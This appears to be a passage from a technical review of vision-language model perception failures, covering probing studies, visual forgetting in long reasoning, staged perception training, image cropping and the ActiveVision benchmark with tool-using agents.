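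Tests that change a model's internal vectors give stronger evidence of whether it uses the information in them. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced evidence for the right answer through the layers of three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. The evidence was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the last layers. When they swapped internal vectors between inputs, the answer changed only if the vectors came from late layers. This confirms that information can be readable in a layer without being in use there. It doesn't show that the delay causes errors, because a model may form its answer just as late when it is right.

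Probes need access to a model's internal vectors, which the developers of the strongest closed models don't provide, so the evidence for unused information comes mainly from open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, some of them several years old. Tests that don't need this access could include stronger models, but the ARC-style study used GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, and PARA diagnosed only open models. PARA and *Encoded but Unused* have no model in common, so their figures can't be combined to work out how often a model had already encoded the answer when a better description corrected its error.

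## Do longer reasoning, training or a second look correct these errors?

Giving models a better description of the image corrected many errors in the diagnostic studies, but someone who asks about a photograph usually can't supply one. The model can instead reason for longer, and its developers can train it to read images more accurately. Some models can also crop and enlarge part of an image, which gives them visual detail they didn't have when they started to answer.

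### Reasoning for longer

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, measured how much each part of a chain of thought contributes to accuracy. They interrupted three open reasoning models, each with 7 billion parameters, at commas, full stops and line breaks, and made them answer immediately. The first part of the reasoning raised accuracy considerably, but further reasoning added little. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on details of the image, accuracy later fell by more than 2% from its peak, erasing most of the earlier gain.

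GPT-5 then sorted the wrong answers of one model, Vision-R1, by main cause, attributing 55% to misreading the image and 33% to faulty logic. Tian and colleagues call an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. They put the recoverable share at 32%, either of the perception errors or of all errors. If it is of all errors, well over half of the perception errors were recoverable. They acknowledge that this is a loose measure. A model that answers at ten points has ten chances to hit on the right option, and a user wouldn't know which of the ten answers to trust.

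In a more direct test, GPT-5 wrote short claims about each image without seeing the question, such as that a bus sits on a black flatbed trailer. Half the claims were true and half were false. The researchers cut off the chain of thought at various points, appended a claim and had the model being tested judge it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B became less accurate the further it had reasoned, until it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Some of this decline may have come from the odd format, in which a claim about the image interrupts a long calculation.

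The proposed cause is "visual forgetting". As the chain grows, the share of the model's attention on the image drops to almost nothing. Some drop is unavoidable, because each new word takes some of the attention. To test whether the drop matters, Tian and colleagues inserted a smaller, lower-resolution copy of the image at four points in the reasoning. Final accuracy rose by about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" helped less. These gains are small for what the researchers call the fundamental cause, although the copies' lower resolution may have limited them.

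Tian and colleagues then turned the claims into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for a correct final answer in the right format. Their version adds a third term:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1 · R_perception

R_perception = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, where wₖ = exp(1.5 · aₖ/T)

Here sₖ is 1 if the model judges claim k correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and aₖ is the claim's position in a chain of T tokens. A claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start, because the model does worst at the end. The third term counts only if the final answer is right, so the model can't get it just by writing a trivially short chain.

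After this training, the model judged about 90% of the claims correctly throughout its reasoning. The training rewarded this directly, so other benchmarks are better evidence. On six of them, the new method averaged 56.0%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. In a smaller experiment, using the claims as extra training questions raised the average only from 49.0% to 49.3%, while using them as checks during the reasoning raised it to 51.0%. The gain therefore doesn't come only from the extra data. Rewarding the model directly for attending to the image hardly helped, which suggests that a model can attend to an image more without reading it better.

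Prompting a model to reason can also make it less accurate. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models of at most 9 billion parameters, giving them several solved examples before each question. When the examples included written reasoning, two of the best models at counting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower on counting questions.

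Across all nine tasks, chain-of-thought prompting had a smaller effect than Dogan and colleagues' summary suggests, which concludes that it made every model worse. Adding reasoning to four examples similar to the question changed the models' average scores by between −2.3 and +1.5 points, and 10 of the 26 improved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the reasoning, and when people checked 450 examples, they accepted only 82% of the final answers.

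Some models invented visual details while reasoning, which is a failure of perception. Others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, or reasoned correctly and then gave an answer that did not match their reasoning. Lower scores with chain of thought therefore only partly reflect worse perception.

Longer reasoning does, however, help with questions that take several steps. Thinking raised Qwen3-VL-235B's score on GroundingME's spatial descriptions by 24 points, and longer reasoning helped open models count the different colours in objects made of cubes. The early gains in Tian and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this. Reasoning helps most when the model has already identified the relevant details and still has to combine them.

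### Training perception by itself

In Yang and colleagues' experiments with PARA, ordinary reinforcement learning improved mathematics more than perception. In *From Seeing to Thinking*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained perception in a separate stage.

Wu and colleagues started from 15,000 photographs with detailed captions. A language model that was given only the captions wrote questions about small details and positions. The researchers then kept a question only if a VLM answered it correctly from the caption but wrongly from the photograph. The VLM could evidently do the reasoning these questions need, so its errors on the photographs were probably errors of perception.

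The training has three stages, all of which reward correct answers:

1. the perception questions;
2. mathematics problems in text, without images;
3. problems that combine images and reasoning, such as geometry and questions about documents.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues mixed all the questions together and trained for the same number of steps. They also tried reversing the order of the stages and, separately, replacing the first stage with training the model to imitate captions. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four visual mathematics benchmarks and four perception benchmarks.

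| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: perception | Qwen3-VL-8B: mathematics | Qwen3-VL-8B: perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 76.3 | 45.2 | 79.2 |
| All questions mixed | 40.7 | 76.0 | 49.6 | 79.7 |
| Three stages in order | 42.3 | 77.2 | 51.1 | 80.4 |
| Three stages reversed | 37.7 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 79.6 |
| Captions in the first stage | 37.0 | 75.7 | 51.1 | 79.2 |

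Training in three stages beat mixed training by about 1.5 points in mathematics and about 1 point in perception. Part of this advantage may come from the image encoder, which Wu and colleagues trained in the staged version but left unchanged in the mixed one. The order of the stages mattered a lot for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only slightly for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, and swapping just the first two stages made little difference to either model. Replacing the perception questions with captions also harmed the older model far more.

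Training removed few misreadings. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning on 3,044 questions from three mathematics benchmarks. It found perception errors in 857 answers before training, 805 after mixed training and 781 after staged training, which is 9% fewer than before training. The difference between mixed and staged training is too small to rely on, because people who checked 40 answers agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on only 33.

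The staged model did reason more briefly. Its answers were 21% shorter than the mixed model's on the validation questions and 7% to 13% shorter on the mathematics benchmarks. Wu and colleagues explain this with a geometry problem in which the mixed model assigned a side length of 73 to the wrong part of a triangle. It checked the diagram several times and misread it the same way each time, which made its chain of thought long. The staged model read the diagram correctly at the start and finished quickly. All the models in these experiments were small, so larger ones may respond differently.

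### How a second look works

The model in the geometry example went back to the same visual tokens. A crop gives it new ones. Suppose a mug in the photograph of the dresser has a chip 12 pixels across, and someone asks, "Is the red mug on the top shelf chipped?" The steps might be these:

1. The software shrinks the photograph, which leaves the chip only 8 pixels across and perhaps too small to recognise.
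2. The model estimates where the mug is and requests a crop, either by giving coordinates or by writing a line of code.
3. A program cuts a region of 600 × 450 pixels from the original file and enlarges it threefold. The chip is now 36 pixels across, wider than a 28-pixel patch.
4. The encoder processes the crop, and the new visual tokens join the sequence. The model answers or requests another crop.

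The second step still depends on localisation. Suppose there is another red mug on the shelf below, and the model crops that one by mistake. It gets a sharp view of an intact rim and answers "no". The crop no longer shows which shelf the mug is on, so the model has little reason to suspect an error. A crop of bare wall would be easier to recover from, because the model could recognise that the mug is missing and try elsewhere. ActiView, a benchmark that has been used to test GPT-4 models, includes a similar step in which the model discards views it recognises as irrelevant.

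A short calculation shows how much the wrong crops matter. Let p be the chance that the crop contains the right mug, a the model's accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it doesn't:

accuracy with cropping = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose a model answers 60% of yes/no questions correctly without cropping and 95% with the right crop. If it guesses at random when the crop is wrong, its accuracy on wrong crops is 50%, and cropping improves overall accuracy only if more than 22% of crops are right. If wrong crops usually show a similar object for which the opposite answer is true, accuracy on them might be 10%, and more than 59% of crops must be right. Cropping is therefore riskiest in scenes with many distractors of the same category. On MIMO-Bench, which consists of such scenes, letting models choose their own crops raised scores by between less than one point and 17 points.

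Choosing what to look at is also difficult in three dimensions. In *3DHarnessBench* (2026), models write code that reconstructs an object, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M3 did worse when they had to choose their own views of it. Gemini's reconstructions improved substantially when it received the views that Claude Fable 5 had collected, so its own choice of views had made them worse. MiniMax M3 had trouble using good views as well as choosing them. This comparison covered only ten objects.

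### From visual search to code

In *V\** (2024), Penghao Wu and Saining Xie argued for guided visual search as a core mechanism for VLMs. Their benchmark, V\*Bench, tests models on small details in large photographs. Small open models now do well on it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.6% after mixed training and 83.8% after staged training. Mixed training ordered from easy to hard questions also reached 83.8%, so the gain doesn't require separate stages.

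DeepEyes, an open model from 2025, learned through reinforcement learning to zoom in while it reasons, but it doesn't do especially well on harder tests. Wizwand's *Vision Reasoning on Tunnel Vision, BabyVision, and TRACER-Bench* (2026), a table from a site that collects benchmark results, lists overall scores of 28.5 for DeepEyes, 30.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 61.8 for GPT-5.2 and 98.3 for people. DeepEyes is older than the other two models, so its low score is weak evidence that zooming doesn't help.

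A model that can run code can not only crop an image but also, for instance, raise its contrast or count connected areas of one colour. The benefit varies between models. On BabyVision, access to Python helped Qwen3.8-27B far more than Qwen3.7-Plus.

### ActiveVision: questions that need many looks

One good crop may be enough to find a chip in a mug, but other questions require looking at many places in turn. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 such questions, five from each of 17 tasks. Some tasks require scanning the whole image, for example to count the separate areas of grassland in an aerial view. Others require the model to follow a rope through its crossings and list the labels it passes, or to count the pieces of fabric whose outline matches a template.

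A program drew each puzzle, which fixed the correct answer. An image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic picture, such as a maze with hedges for walls. The positions, outlines and routes are random, so they are hard to put into words. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise spatial relations, too many for a short description. A model that describes the picture once and then reasons from its description should therefore fail.

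Six models answered without tools at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 9 of the 85 questions correctly (10.6%), but it scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per question, so the image generator can't have spoiled many of the puzzles. With only 85 questions, GPT-5.5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. This makes the ranking of the models uncertain, but even 19% is far below the human average.

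As a control, GPT-5.5 answered the 85 questions without the images and with reasoning switched off. It got 2 right (2.4%), so the wording reveals little about the answers. It also scored 2.4% with the images and reasoning still off, so the images alone did not measurably help.

Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per question. Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at all at 31 times the cost per question. In two tasks that involve finding which parts of a pair of pictures differ, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off missed 73% of the real differences and reported false ones in 21% of the identical parts. At medium and higher settings, it reported no differences at all, so it missed every real one. More reasoning seems to have led it to settle on "no difference" as the safe answer.

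The other mistakes also followed patterns. Models undercounted, and the share of objects they left out grew with the true number. When listing what a path passes, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and no model listed a whole path correctly. Because the errors came so early, small slips accumulating over a long path can't be the main explanation.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably keep returning to an image to form and test hypotheses. That may be true, but a model without tools can return only to its original visual tokens, which may not contain the exact path of a rope. The test therefore can't distinguish a failure to look again from a lack of detail in the tokens.

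### ActiveVision with image tools

Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the models as coding agents that could write and run programs and view the resulting images. The table shows accuracy in percent and the average time per question with tools.

| | Without tools | With code and image tools | Minutes per question with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 50.6 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 37.6 | 12.5 |
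| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 24.7 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.9 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.7 | – | – |
| People | 96.1 | – | – |

These gains are much larger than those from longer reasoning. A low score without tools also doesn't always mean a low score with them, since Claude Fable 5 went from well behind GPT-5.5 to well ahead when both had tools. About half of the agents' tool calls ran code and the other half opened images, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Tools are also expensive, at $2.74 to $7.63 per question.

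The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it matches. They solved 43% to 66% of those questions. Out of 25 tracing questions, GPT-5.5 solved 1, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 3 and Claude Fable 5 solved 10. No agent ever gave the right number of closed loops in a tangle.

Realistic textures caused many of the errors. In one puzzle, the agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of lines laid out on cobblestones. For a connected network whose lines meet only at its points, the number follows from Euler's formula:

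enclosed areas = lines − points + 1

The network had 77 lines and 68 points, so the answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The agent separated the network from the background by colour, but its program failed to distinguish parts of the network from the cobblestones and found only 67 lines and 56 points. The agent's reasoning was sound, but these counts gave the wrong answer, 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

Textures may also explain why Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5% on BabyVision with Python but only about 50% on ActiveVision. BabyVision's drawings are probably cleaner and so easier for a program to process.

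An agent can catch such mistakes by looking at its program's output, but this requires the same ability to read images that the code was meant to replace. In one maze puzzle, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent viewed the marked picture, concluded that the route never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer.
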